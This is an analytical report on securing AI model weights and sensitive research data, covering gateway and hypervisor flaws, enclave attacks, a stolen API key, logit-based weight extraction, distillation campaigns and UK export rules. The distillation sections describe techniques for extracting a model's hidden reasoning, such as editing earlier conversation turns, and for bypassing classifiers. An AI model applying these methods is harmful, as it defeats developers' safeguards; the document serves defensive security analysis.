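In August, Citrix fixed another flaw, which let attackers bypass the login, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities impacting Citrix NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* (2026).

The largest attacks came in September. Jones (2026) reported in *Mass exploitation of Citrix NetScaler* that hackers with suspected links to a state used new flaws against dozens of companies and government agencies in Europe and North America. The campaign went back to at least the start of the month, but Google Cloud's *Defending Against Active Exploitation of Citrix NetScaler ADC and Gateway Appliances* (2026) dates the company's discovery of the attacks to late September. Citrix released fixes, but within days attackers were using another flaw on the newly patched gateways, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Exploitation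 of Citrix NetScaler Zero-Day Hits Appliances Patched Days Earlier*.

### Why a patch doesn't end a stolen session

The best-documented token leak is still Citrix Bleed, which attackers were using by August 2023, about two months before Citrix released a fix. Affiliates of the ransomware group LockBit used it to get into Boeing's parts and distribution business, according to *#StopRansomware* (2023), a joint US and Australian advisory from CISA, the FBI, MS-ISAC and ASD's ACSC.

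The leak let attackers bypass multi-factor login because the gateway accepts a session token, even a stolen copy, in place of a new login. Malware on a user's device can steal only that user's token, but a leaking gateway can expose the tokens of anyone connected at the time.

Installing the fix stops the gateway from leaking more tokens but doesn't cancel those that attackers already have. The gateway keeps a record of each open session and accepts its token until the session expires or an administrator ends it. After a similar leak in 2025, the Dutch NCSC's *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in Citrix NetScaler ADC en NetScaler Gateway* (2025) told organisations to install the update and then end all active sessions. The update has to come first because a user who logs in again before it is installed gets a new token that can also leak.

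Ending sessions forces everyone to log in again and may destroy unsaved work, but it takes only minutes. A more lasting defence is to tie each token to a secret key in the client's security chip. The gateway then checks that the client has the key, so a token copied from the gateway's memory doesn't work on the thief's computer.

None of this removes an attacker who has installed their own software on the gateway. During the September attacks, Jones (2026) warned customers in *Citrix NetScaler exploitation began days before public notification* to look for signs of a break-in before installing the update, because the update might not clean an infected system. Such signs can be hard to find. SC Media reported that attackers broke into several critical Dutch organisations in 2025 through another NetScaler flaw and then removed the evidence. The public prosecution service was among the victims.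 A company should therefore send the gateway's logs to a separate machine, where someone who controls the gateway can't edit them.

The damage to an AI company depends on what the hijacked accounts can do, as with a hacked client, but here the attacker can choose the account with the most access.

### The remote desktop service

Each hosted machine behind the gateway runs a program that accepts remote desktop connections. In older versions of Windows, a flaw in this program called BlueKeep let anyone who could connect to the program run their own code on the machine without logging in.

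Microsoft released a fix for BlueKeep in May 2019, even for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, which it no longer supported. It feared a worm that would spread automatically from each infected machine to others. Two weeks later, the security researcher Robert Graham scanned the internet and found about 950,000 machines that were still vulnerable. No worm appeared, but that November attackers used BlueKeep to install programs that mine cryptocurrency, and their attempts crashed many of the machines they attacked.

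Administrators could also reduce the risk by requiring users to log in before the session started. This kept strangers away from the faulty code, but not someone with a stolen password.

A hosted machine that only makes outgoing connections, as in Microsoft's cloud services, would not have been exposed to BlueKeep from the internet. But an attacker who had already taken over one desktop might have reached the others over the internal network. A company can prevent this by blocking traffic between desktops, which rarely need to connect to each other.

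### The hypervisor

The hypervisor keeps users' virtual machines apart on one physical server. In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, fixed three flaws in VMware's hypervisors that attackers were already using. Someone with administrator rights inside one virtual machine could combine them to break out, which is called an escape, and take control of the hypervisor. From there they could reach every other virtual machine on the server.

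Microsoft had discovered the attacks and reported them to Broadcom. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable systems, counted more than 41,000 servers that still needed the update. There was no workaround, so administrators had to install the update. In January 2026 the security company Huntress described a set of attack tools that probably used the same flaws. Traces in the tools suggested that someone had been working on them since February 2024, a year before the fix.

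An escape matters most when one server runs both researchers' desktops and the program that reads the weights. Even if the desktop's account has no permission to open the weight files, an attacker who gains control of the hypervisor can read the memory of both virtual machines. Running the desktops on different physical servers from the weights removes this route, and costs little compared with the chips that run a frontier model.

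The requirement for administrator rights gives less protection than it seems to. Researchers often have these rights on their hosted machines so they can install software, and malware that hijacks their session can use those rights too.

### Shared chips

Cloud providers also divide GPUs among customers, often using containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs, but unlike a virtual machine it shares the host's operating system. This makes it faster to start but easier for an attacker to escape from.

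In July 2025 Nvidia fixed a flaw in its Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to its GPUs. The toolkit ran part of its setup with high privileges while trusting settings that came from the container. A customer who could run their own container could therefore take control of the whole host, including other customers' data and models. Wiz, the security company that found the flaw, estimated that 37% of cloud environments had the vulnerable software. Neither company reported any real attacks. Operators could install the update or, until they did, turn off the faulty part of the setup.

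The host's GPUs can also leak data. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination didn't clear a small working memory between programs. On an AMD chip, the researchers read data a chatbot had left in this memory and reconstructed its answer to another user. Nvidia's chips did not have this flaw.

These risks mostly affect customers who rent part of a server. A frontier model needs many GPUs at once, so its developer can reserve whole machines instead of sharing them with other customers. Reserved machines still share the provider's network, management software and staff.

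### The operator

A company that rents its data centre also depends on the operator's security. In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key, used to prove that login tokens are genuine. The hackers could make their own tokens with the key, so they didn't need to steal any from users. They read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department, where they took about 60,000 messages.

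In 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to sign tokens that let them into email accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, called the intrusion preventable in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years earlier, and it never established how the hackers got it. The company cancelled the key and tightened its checks on tokens. Hosted desktops also rely on signed tokens, so a similar theft could let attackers into them.

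The operator also controls the building. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, argue that American AI companies often don't know who rents the racks next to theirs. They write that more than 90% of public data centres rent space to several companies, though these sites hold only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Short-term contractors regularly swap equipment, and one of them could install an altered part. This kind of attack is plausible, but Shah and Feldman name no case in which a neighbouring tenant stole a model. They recommend that companies find out who their neighbours are, which takes little effort.

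### Hiding the weights from the machine's owner

Encryption usually protects data on a disk or a network, but a processor has to decrypt the data to compute with it, and whoever controls the machine can normally read it then. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this. A program runs in an enclave, a protected area whose memory the rest of the machine, including the operating system, can't read. The hardware also disables debugging tools that might reveal what the program is doing.

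*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular), applies this to running a trained model. A full version of the design gives each party the following access.

| Party | Can read | Can't read |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own weights | Users' prompts and answers |
| User | Their own prompts and answers | The weights |
| Cloud provider | Only encrypted data | The weights, prompts and answers |
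| Program in the enclave | Everything it needs to run the model | |

A company can also hide only the weights from the cloud provider and let the provider decrypt prompts before passing them on.

Attestation determines whether an enclave gets the key to the weights:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores them with the cloud provider. A separate key server holds the decryption key.
2. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program inside and signs it.
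3. The enclave sends this signed record to the key server, along with a newly created public key.
4. If the fingerprint matches an approved program, the key server encrypts the decryption key so that only this enclave can open it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory and starts answering prompts.

An attacker who takes over the rest of the server finds only encrypted files. If they start their own program and request the key, the request fails because the program's fingerprint doesn't match.

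An approved program may still have flaws, as on a client. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all parties inspect the source code and build the program themselves, to check that their copy is identical to the approved one. The developer also has to withdraw approval from old versions. Otherwise an attacker could start one with a known flaw, pass the approval check and use the flaw to break in.

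The key server is also a weak point. It is most convenient to host in the developer's own cloud account, but an attacker who takes over an administrator's login there could change the rules and give themselves the key. A server elsewhere avoids this risk but is harder to build securely. For SL4 and SL5, RAND calls for creating and keeping the key inside an enclave.

Large models add another complication because they run on many GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the connections between GPUs out of their analysis, although the one-terabyte example needs at least thirteen H100s. The H100 can decrypt data inside the chip, but Thiergart and colleagues note that isolation on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still depends on an enclave in the CPU next to them.

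### What someone in the building can do

Processors encrypt the data an enclave writes to memory. In 2025 several research groups showed that someone with access to the hardware could defeat this protection by placing a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The board used in *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester and colleagues, 2025) cost less than $50 and worked on an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) extended such attacks to DDR5, the current type, with equipment costing under $1,000.

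The weakness arises because the processor, for speed, encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way each time, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. Chuang and colleagues used these patterns to recover the keys that Intel's processors use to sign attestation records. On AMD's processors, they recovered signing keys that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation key, which a separate security processor holds. They also showed that the stolen Intel keys undermine Nvidia's protection for GPUs, which relies on an enclave in the CPU.

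A thief with an attestation key can sign a false record that an approved enclave is running, and the key server may then send them the key to the weights. The developer can make this harder by accepting records only from particular processors in particular buildings, but that may not stop a thief who works in one of those buildings.

Intel and AMD responded that their designs don't cover physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues called for chips with protection against tampering to close this gap, and they expect such features to take years to develop. Until then, confidential computing protects much better against a hacker who has taken over the server remotely than against a technician who can open it, so operators also need locks, cameras and searches to prevent physical attacks.

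An enclave also can't protect the weights from people who are allowed to read them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to inference, where the program only needs to load a model and answer prompts. A researcher studying individual weights needs a program that shows them. If the company puts the researcher's whole desktop in the enclave, attestation will confirm that the approved desktop is running, but malware that hijacks the session will still see the same weights as the researcher. The benefit is clearer for a customer who rents GPUs and wants to hide their own model from the provider.

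### Fewer targets, each worth more

The usual objection to centralising, that a single breach can expose everything, is good for files that would otherwise be divided among laptops but weaker for model weights. A thief who steals one laptop gets only a small part of the divided files, but any laptop with a copy of the weights holds the whole model.

Suppose 200 researchers have the weights on their laptops, and each laptop has a 1% chance a year of losing them to a thief, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy leaks that year is

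1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

A central system with a 10% chance of losing the weights would be far safer than a large number of laptops that each hold a copy, even though it is a much more attractive target. With only five laptops, the risk would be about 5%, and the central system would be worse. The percentages are invented, but the comparison shows why the number of copies matters so much.

Central services can also be faster to update. Customers of Citrix's managed cloud services were not vulnerable to Citrix Bleed, according to CISA's *Guidance for Addressing Citrix NetScaler ADC and Gateway Vulnerability CVE-2023-4966, Citrix Bleed*. When another memory leak became public in the summer of 2026, Citrix had already updated its managed services by the time the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published its warning, *Vulnerability impacting Citrix NetScaler CVE-2026-8451* (2026). Customers with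 their own gateways had to install updates themselves. On some systems, they also had to change the settings to fix a flaw that could crash the gateway, according to Citrix's *NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway Security Bulletin* of June 2026.

Fast updates help only once a fix exists. Attackers used Citrix Bleed for about two months before there was a fix, and the gateways broken into in October 2026 had all the latest updates. Fast updates protect AI companies least against well-funded states, which these companies worry about most and which are the most likely to know about flaws that nobody else has found.

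The evidence on logs is similarly mixed. In 2023 the State Department noticed the theft of its email because it paid Microsoft for more detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual access. Central hosting had produced the evidence, but most customers had standard plans and couldn't see it until Microsoft agreed, under government pressure, to include more logging at no extra charge. Before signing a contract, an AI company that rents hosted desktops should ask which records it will receive.

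Relying on one gateway can also disrupt work, even when nobody steals anything. Whittaker (2026) reported in *Assume compromise* that organisations around the world took their NetScaler gateways offline during the September attacks, causing outages. An AI company whose researchers all work through one gateway would face the same choice between stopping work and keeping a gateway online that attackers might be using. It could keep a second gateway from another supplier switched off until needed. That would cost money, but it would make it easier to decide to shut down the first.

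The concentration is more worrying when several AI companies rent from the same cloud provider. Each company may have reduced its own risk by moving there, but one stolen signing key or hypervisor flaw could expose all their models.

The case for centrally hosting a single company's weights is still strong, provided that breaking into the gateway isn't enough to reach them. The servers holding the weights can require their own login and a colleague's approval, and refuse any request whose sender has been verified only by the gateway. An attacker who takes over the gateway then has to break into a second system, which should run different software from the gateway.

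## What an account can take without the weights: outputs and computing power

A company can keep every copy of a model in its own data centre and still lose much of the model's value through an ordinary account, because an account lets someone use the weights without possessing them. A thief with a stolen login, or a customer who lied when signing up, gets the same use of the model as an honest customer.

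A thief gains less from using a model through an account than from having its weights, because the developer can still monitor the account and close it. But the developer can't take back answers that someone has saved, and a competitor can train its own model on them. Rented chips raise a similar problem, because users can take away the results of their computation, which may include a newly trained model, even though the chips stay in the building.

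### A stolen key to Claude Mythos Preview

Programs usually query a model through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns an answer. They identify themselves with an API key, a secret string of characters. Anyone who copies the key can use the model as if they were the key's owner.

In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained such a key by exploiting a flaw in a platform for collecting training data. They worked for data-labelling vendors, whose staff write and rate examples for training models. Anthropic confirmed the case in its August 2026 risk report, according to rud.is and The Next Web. The key worked for models outside the contractors' assigned tasks, including Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced that model on 7 April and withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities, The Next Web reported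 that month.

The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them. The model ran without the classifiers (separate programs that check prompts and answers) that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors took no weights, saw no customer data and didn't get into the company's core networks.

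The response took only ninety minutes, but the two weeks before it matter more. Zvi (2026), reviewing the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the contractors were unlikely to have used the model for biological weapons, but worried mainly that they might have saved its answers to train another model. About 10,000 conversations can be enough for that, and a program could collect them in two weeks at 30 an hour.

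Press reports from April probably describe the same incident, though some details differ. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a group including a contractor had guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor. The group had reportedly used the model since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

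A remote desktop would have only partly helped. Even if the models had accepted the key only from hosted machines, the contractors could still have used it from their own remote desktops.

Criminals steal customers' keys too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They took AI API keys during several break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Such activity is hard to spot from a single request, and it appears under a legitimate customer's name.

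### Can answers reveal the weights?

In 2024 Carlini and colleagues showed, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, that an API could reveal a small part of the weights themselves. A language model's final step multiplies *h*, a list of *d* numbers that represents the text so far, by a matrix *W* with one row for each possible token. This gives every token a score:

z = W h

The list of scores, *z*, may have tens of thousands of entries, but it can vary in only *d* independent directions. Someone who collects more than *d* complete lists of scores can therefore work out *d*, which the developer may have kept secret. They can also recover *W*, apart from an unknown *d* × *d* transformation.

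The APIs of the time returned probabilities for only the most likely tokens, but they also let customers raise or lower individual tokens' scores. Combining these two features gave enough information to reconstruct the complete list. Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layers of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. One defence the researchers suggested was to prevent customers from combining the two features.

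The method reveals only the model's last layer. For a competitor who wants the model's abilities, copying its behaviour is more practical.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as transferring abilities to a smaller model "with minimal performance loss".

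The student reads a prompt *x* and learns to predict the teacher's answer, one token at a time. Training adjusts its weights to reduce

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the teacher's token at position *t* and *p* is the probability the student gave it. A developer that distils its own model can also show the student the probabilities the teacher gave to every other token, which contain more information per answer. An outsider usually has only the text, and makes up for it with more examples.

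The most valuable text is often the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because it shows the student how to work through a problem. Distillers also collect records of the commands agents ran and the results. They can also use the teacher to grade answers instead of writing them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme so that the grades could serve as rewards in training.

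Anthropic's August risk report, as summarised by rud.is, defines an attack as successful if the attacker collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them produces a real improvement on tests of agents in coding, hacking or biology. This is a threshold for harm, and copying most of what a frontier model can do would presumably take far more.

Even so, 10,000 transcripts are tiny compared with a terabyte of weights. At 2 kilobytes each, they total 20 megabytes. They could leave in under three hours under the egress limit of 16 kilobits per second, which is strict enough to hold back compressed weights for a year. Someone could also film them from a remote desktop in 67 minutes by showing a new screen of 5,000 characters every second. Transcripts of long coding tasks might be fifty times longer and so take about six days to send or 56 hours to film, but a determined employee could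 still manage either.

The student doesn't get the teacher's weights, and it may do badly on tasks unlike those it was trained on. It also lacks the teacher's safeguards, because the classifiers run on the developer's servers and aren't in the transcripts, and a distiller can discard any answer in which the teacher refused. Anthropic reports that dangerous abilities can still carry over. In its research, a distilled model could help with biological or hacking tasks even when the transcripts contained little about either, apparently because general reasoning ability helps with almost everything.

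### The campaigns Anthropic counted

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges in total. In September Anthropic described further campaigns by seven companies, including the original three. The table gives the minimum number of exchanges it attributed to each.

| Company | February account | September account | Period of the September count |
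|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | | No count | |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total, though not every exchange is a training example. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' output. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days, through 5,380 accounts, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used Claude largely to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its systems for developing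 models.

Anthropic is well placed to count traffic on its own service. It attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. But it competes with the accused companies and supports export controls on chips, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its evidence is weaker on how much the campaigns achieved. Anthropic reports that Claude transcripts helped train Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it has no versions of those models trained without the transcripts for comparison.

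Limits on single accounts do little against campaigns of this size. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds, which a busy coding agent could easily match. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

Most of the companies got these accounts through resellers that sign up with false identities and stolen cards or keys. One reseller in the February account ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Distillation can be even harder to detect when the training company never sends a prompt. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. The prompts came from real users with their own questions,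 so nothing in them would have looked suspicious.

### Making transcripts less useful

A developer can also make the transcripts that distillers collect less useful for training a student model. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. A newer defence covers the comments an agent writes between its actions, which also reveal its reasoning. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrites any such comment of 50 to 500 tokens as a shorter paraphrase.

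Anthropic tested the defences by training models on real transcripts from its service. According to rud.is, the defences clearly reduced how much these models improved on coding and hacking tests, but the biology results were mixed. By mid-July the rewriting protected only Claude Fable 5, and a bug had weakened it on one part of the service for a few days after that model's launch. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

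The September account shows why. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to get the hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover full reasoning that Anthropic had replaced with a coded reference. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that come before the reasoning, a common way to make Claude reveal it.

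The best evidence that safeguards can work is Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills. Zhipu gave up after Fable's stronger safeguards degraded its results. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they considered weaker, and Zhipu could still collect useful material there. A developer that defends only its newest model may therefore send distillers to the next best one.

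These defences also affect honest customers. A programmer who sees only a summary of the model's reasoning will find it harder to tell why it made a mistake. Anthropic is also moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, since some misuse is visible only across many requests. That is reasonable for detecting stolen keys, but some customers chose the service on the condition that it kept nothing. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, it can require proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it. This inconveniences most customers only slightly and hinders resellers much more, although a reseller can pay someone to pass the check.

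### Would fewer chips reach customers?

Cale's claim that remote desktops would reduce the number of GPUs sent to customers is literally true, because a customer who rents chips never receives them.

Sharing could also reduce the number of chips needed. Suppose 1,000 employees each need a GPU for two hours of an eight-hour day, at random times. If every laptop has its own GPU, the company must buy 1,000. If the employees share GPUs in a data centre, an average of 250 would be in use at once, and about 290 would almost always be enough. The saving would be smaller in practice, because people tend to work hardest before the same deadlines.

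The claim has less bearing on how much computing customers can do. A hosted chip that is busy all day does several times the work of a laptop chip that sits mostly idle, and lower prices may encourage people to use more. Hosting can also give computing power to customers who couldn't lawfully buy the chips. Moving chips into data centres clearly helps prevent smuggling, but it does much less to control who can train a powerful model unless the host checks its customers and is willing to refuse some.

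### What a host can and can't know

A chip seller has little control after delivery. A host can require identification before a customer starts, record when they log in and which machines they use, and cut them off within minutes. It can also measure how much computing they do without looking at their programs, because

operations ≤ number of chips × time × maximum speed of each chip.

A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for three months can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming a realistic 400 trillion operations per second per chip. That is three times the amount above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A host would notice an order of that size, but a chip seller might never learn that several buyers had combined their purchases.

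The purpose of the work is much harder to determine. The same chips can train a language model, run one for customers or simulate the weather. Patterns of network traffic and power use give some clues, but a customer can try to imitate those of a more innocent job. Confidential computing makes it harder still, because the protection that keeps a customer's model secret from the host also hides misuse. A host could ask for attestation that the customer is running an approved program, but researchers change their programs constantly.

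The host may not know who the customer is, either. Anthropic found that one Claude account, opened with a randomly generated email address, belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. The customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, and one spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic could tell the customers apart because it could read their messages, but a company that rents out whole servers usually sees only the account and the bill.

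A January 2026 US rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the company that receives the chips to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must also give the US government a list of intended remote users who are in, or whose parent companies are in, China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The list is useful only if the data centre can find out who is behind each account.

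### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company receives them, as Greenberg Traurig explains. A Chinese company's branch in Malaysia therefore couldn't buy the chips without a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian data centre that had bought them lawfully.

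On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, announced a rule to close this gap. Its stated aim is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the agency had dealt with public comments.

The rule came into force on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China and Hong Kong. The rule controls the chips and what the data centre does with them, so the government doesn't have to treat each login as an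 export.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the US government sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. Shipments to qualifying companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them.

### The case against restricting rented chips

Companies that rent computing power are easier to monitor than companies that own it. If a Chinese company trains its models on American chips in a foreign data centre, the host can measure the work and, under government pressure, stop it. If restrictions on renting push the company to use Chinese chips at home, foreign governments lose both the information and the ability to intervene, and Chinese chipmakers gain customers they might not otherwise have had. This is a good argument for licensing some rentals on condition that the host keeps records and reports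 large jobs. It is a weaker argument for having no rule, because hosts had little reason to report anything while renting was unrestricted.

The licence requirement also burdens companies with no ties to China. A Malaysian data centre that serves only local hospitals may now have to wait for a licence to buy chips, while a nearby American competitor qualifies for the exemption. Governments in the five countries could reasonably see this as favouring US cloud companies, and may buy elsewhere when they can.

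Restricting chips may also make distillation more attractive, because a company with little computing power gains more from copying a model than one that can run its own experiments. Anthropic argues instead that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so limiting them restricts both distillation and independent training. Both effects are plausible. A distiller generates the transcripts on Anthropic's chips but needs its own to train a large student model on them, so a shortage would probably limit large projects more than small ones.

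Enforcement may be the hardest part. A company could divide its work among several data centres so that none provides a "significant" amount. This is difficult for a single large training run, whose chips have to exchange data constantly, but easy for running many separate copies of a finished model. The company could also rent through another that appears unconnected to it. According to Anthropic, MiniMax has already done something similar to get access to models, by running a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A data centre that checked only the name on the contract would probably have accepted the shell company as a customer.

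## Research data already kept behind remote desktops

Statisticians and health researchers have long needed to let outsiders work on sensitive data without giving them a copy. In a secure research environment, also known as a trusted research environment, approved researchers log in to a hosted machine, analyse census or health records there, and take away only their results. Such environments are the closest working precedent for letting AI staff work near model weights. In April 2026, records from one of the best-known of these environments were offered for sale online.

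### From accreditation to a released table

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) says its Secure Research Service had 868 active projects in July 2026. More than 5,000 accredited researchers can apply to use over 140 datasets, according to *SOAR*, a project page from DARE UK, a British programme that funds work on secure research environments.

A researcher first needs accreditation. The accreditation training covers data security, personal responsibility and the basics of publishing statistics without revealing anything about individuals, according to the Bennett Institute's *The OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023). The project needs separate approval, and ONS removes names and other identifying details from the data before researchers see it.

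Where researchers may log in depends on the data. ONS's *Accessing the Secure Research Service* describes three levels of access. At the strictest level, researchers must use a supervised site such as an ONS Safe Room or a SafePod, a small self-contained room usually at a university. The other levels also allow access from the researcher's office or home, if their employer meets ONS's security standards. If any dataset in a project requires the strictest level, that level applies to the whole project.

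A researcher working from home must use their employer's device and private network and be at the address they registered. They may use a phone only to receive a login code, and they may not log in from abroad. These rules matter because the researcher can read individual records on the screen, and nobody checks what appears there before the researcher sees it.

Researchers must request permission to take anything out. ONS staff check that each file, whether a table, a piece of text or a full paper, fits the project's aims and protects the people in the data, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*. Two people independently review each file by hand before ONS releases it. These checks work only if the clipboard and other features that could move data out of the remote desktop are turned off.

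Besides names, the checkers look for numbers that could identify someone. Suppose one table shows that 40 people in a town have a disease, and another shows 39 after leaving out everyone over 90. Anyone who subtracts the two learns that exactly one person over 90 has the disease, and a neighbour may know who that is. Researchers usually prevent this by rounding the numbers or leaving out very small ones.

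### The Five Safes

ONS organises these controls under a framework called the Five Safes, which grew out of a four-part version from 2003. Many other environments use it, but its headings leave many details unspecified. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health, genetic and lifestyle data on 500,000 volunteers, also follows the Five Safes. The table compares ONS's version with the one UK Biobank (2026) set out in its June report on the breach.

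| Heading | ONS | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Trained and accredited researchers | Vetted researchers |
| Safe projects | Ethical research that benefits the public | Approved health research in the public interest |
| Safe data | Identifying details removed | Identifying details removed |
| Safe settings | Secure technology and approved locations | A contract requiring the institution to keep the data secure |
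| Safe outputs | Staff check results before release | Staff review researchers' publications |

The last two rows differ most. UK Biobank wrote its version when researchers still downloaded the data to their own computers, so its safe setting was mainly a promise. Reviewing publications can reveal misuse, but only after the data has left.

### OpenSAFELY

The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs OpenSAFELY, a platform for English health records. A researcher writes an analysis program and tests it on made-up data. The platform then runs the program on the real records, and the researcher sees only summary results, not the records themselves. OpenSAFELY's *Onboarding new users* links to the code from all previous projects, so outsiders can see what each one did.

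Researchers can't photograph patient records that never appear on their screens, and malware on their laptops can't capture them. A program could still write individual records into a results file, by mistake or on purpose. OpenSAFELY's *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server* therefore requires researchers to remove revealing details from their results and trained staff to check the files before release.

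### How long checking takes

*Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (Bennett Institute, 2023) reports that the service received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, with a median of five files each. Staff answered 49% of requests within two days and 91% within seven. An answer could be a request for changes, so researchers sometimes waited longer for a usable file.

When reviewers timed 75 requests, about 55% took less than ten minutes to read and about 95% took less than half an hour. Most of the delay was therefore time in the queue, which more staff could shorten.

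The Bennett Institute gave its turnaround for checking outputs as five days, but ONS told researchers in an undated newsletter, *Service updates*, to allow at least ten working days and said the recent average was closer to fifteen. Smith, Albashir and colleagues, in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, call this final stage a major bottleneck for research on confidential data. ONS has since tested a tool that does part of the checking automatically.

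None of these figures measures how often a checker missed something revealing, which would be the most useful number for anyone building a similar system.

### How UK Biobank's records left

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records. One of the three described tables covering all 500,000 participants, including their diagnosis codes.

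UK Biobank traced two of the three listings to hospitals where, according to the lead researchers, someone outside the project had used a registered colleague's account. The source of the third is still unclear, because its screenshot matched one hospital's project while the dataset came from another's. UK Biobank relied on the institutions' explanations, which it couldn't verify. It believes nobody bought the data, although a contractor working for it obtained an extract from one listing.

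The records came from a hosted platform that was supposed to prevent this. UK Biobank opened the platform to all researchers in 2021 and made it the default in 2024. By August of that year, it had marked every file it supplied as non-downloadable. But researchers still needed to export their results, and the platform didn't check what the exported files contained. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone altered the protected tables and exported them as if they were results.

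Both the rules and the technology failed. Researchers had to complete training before logging in, and the contract prohibited them from exporting the records. But the platform blocked exports of only the original files, so researchers could export modified copies. It also couldn't detect that someone other than the owner was using an account. UK Biobank has introduced multi-factor login, but this doesn't stop a registered researcher from logging in and letting a colleague take over.

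Detection also failed. The company that runs the platform reports unusual downloads only after they happen. UK Biobank's internet searches for exposed data missed every listing. An independent expert who reviewed the case concluded that UK Biobank might not have found out without the tip-off.

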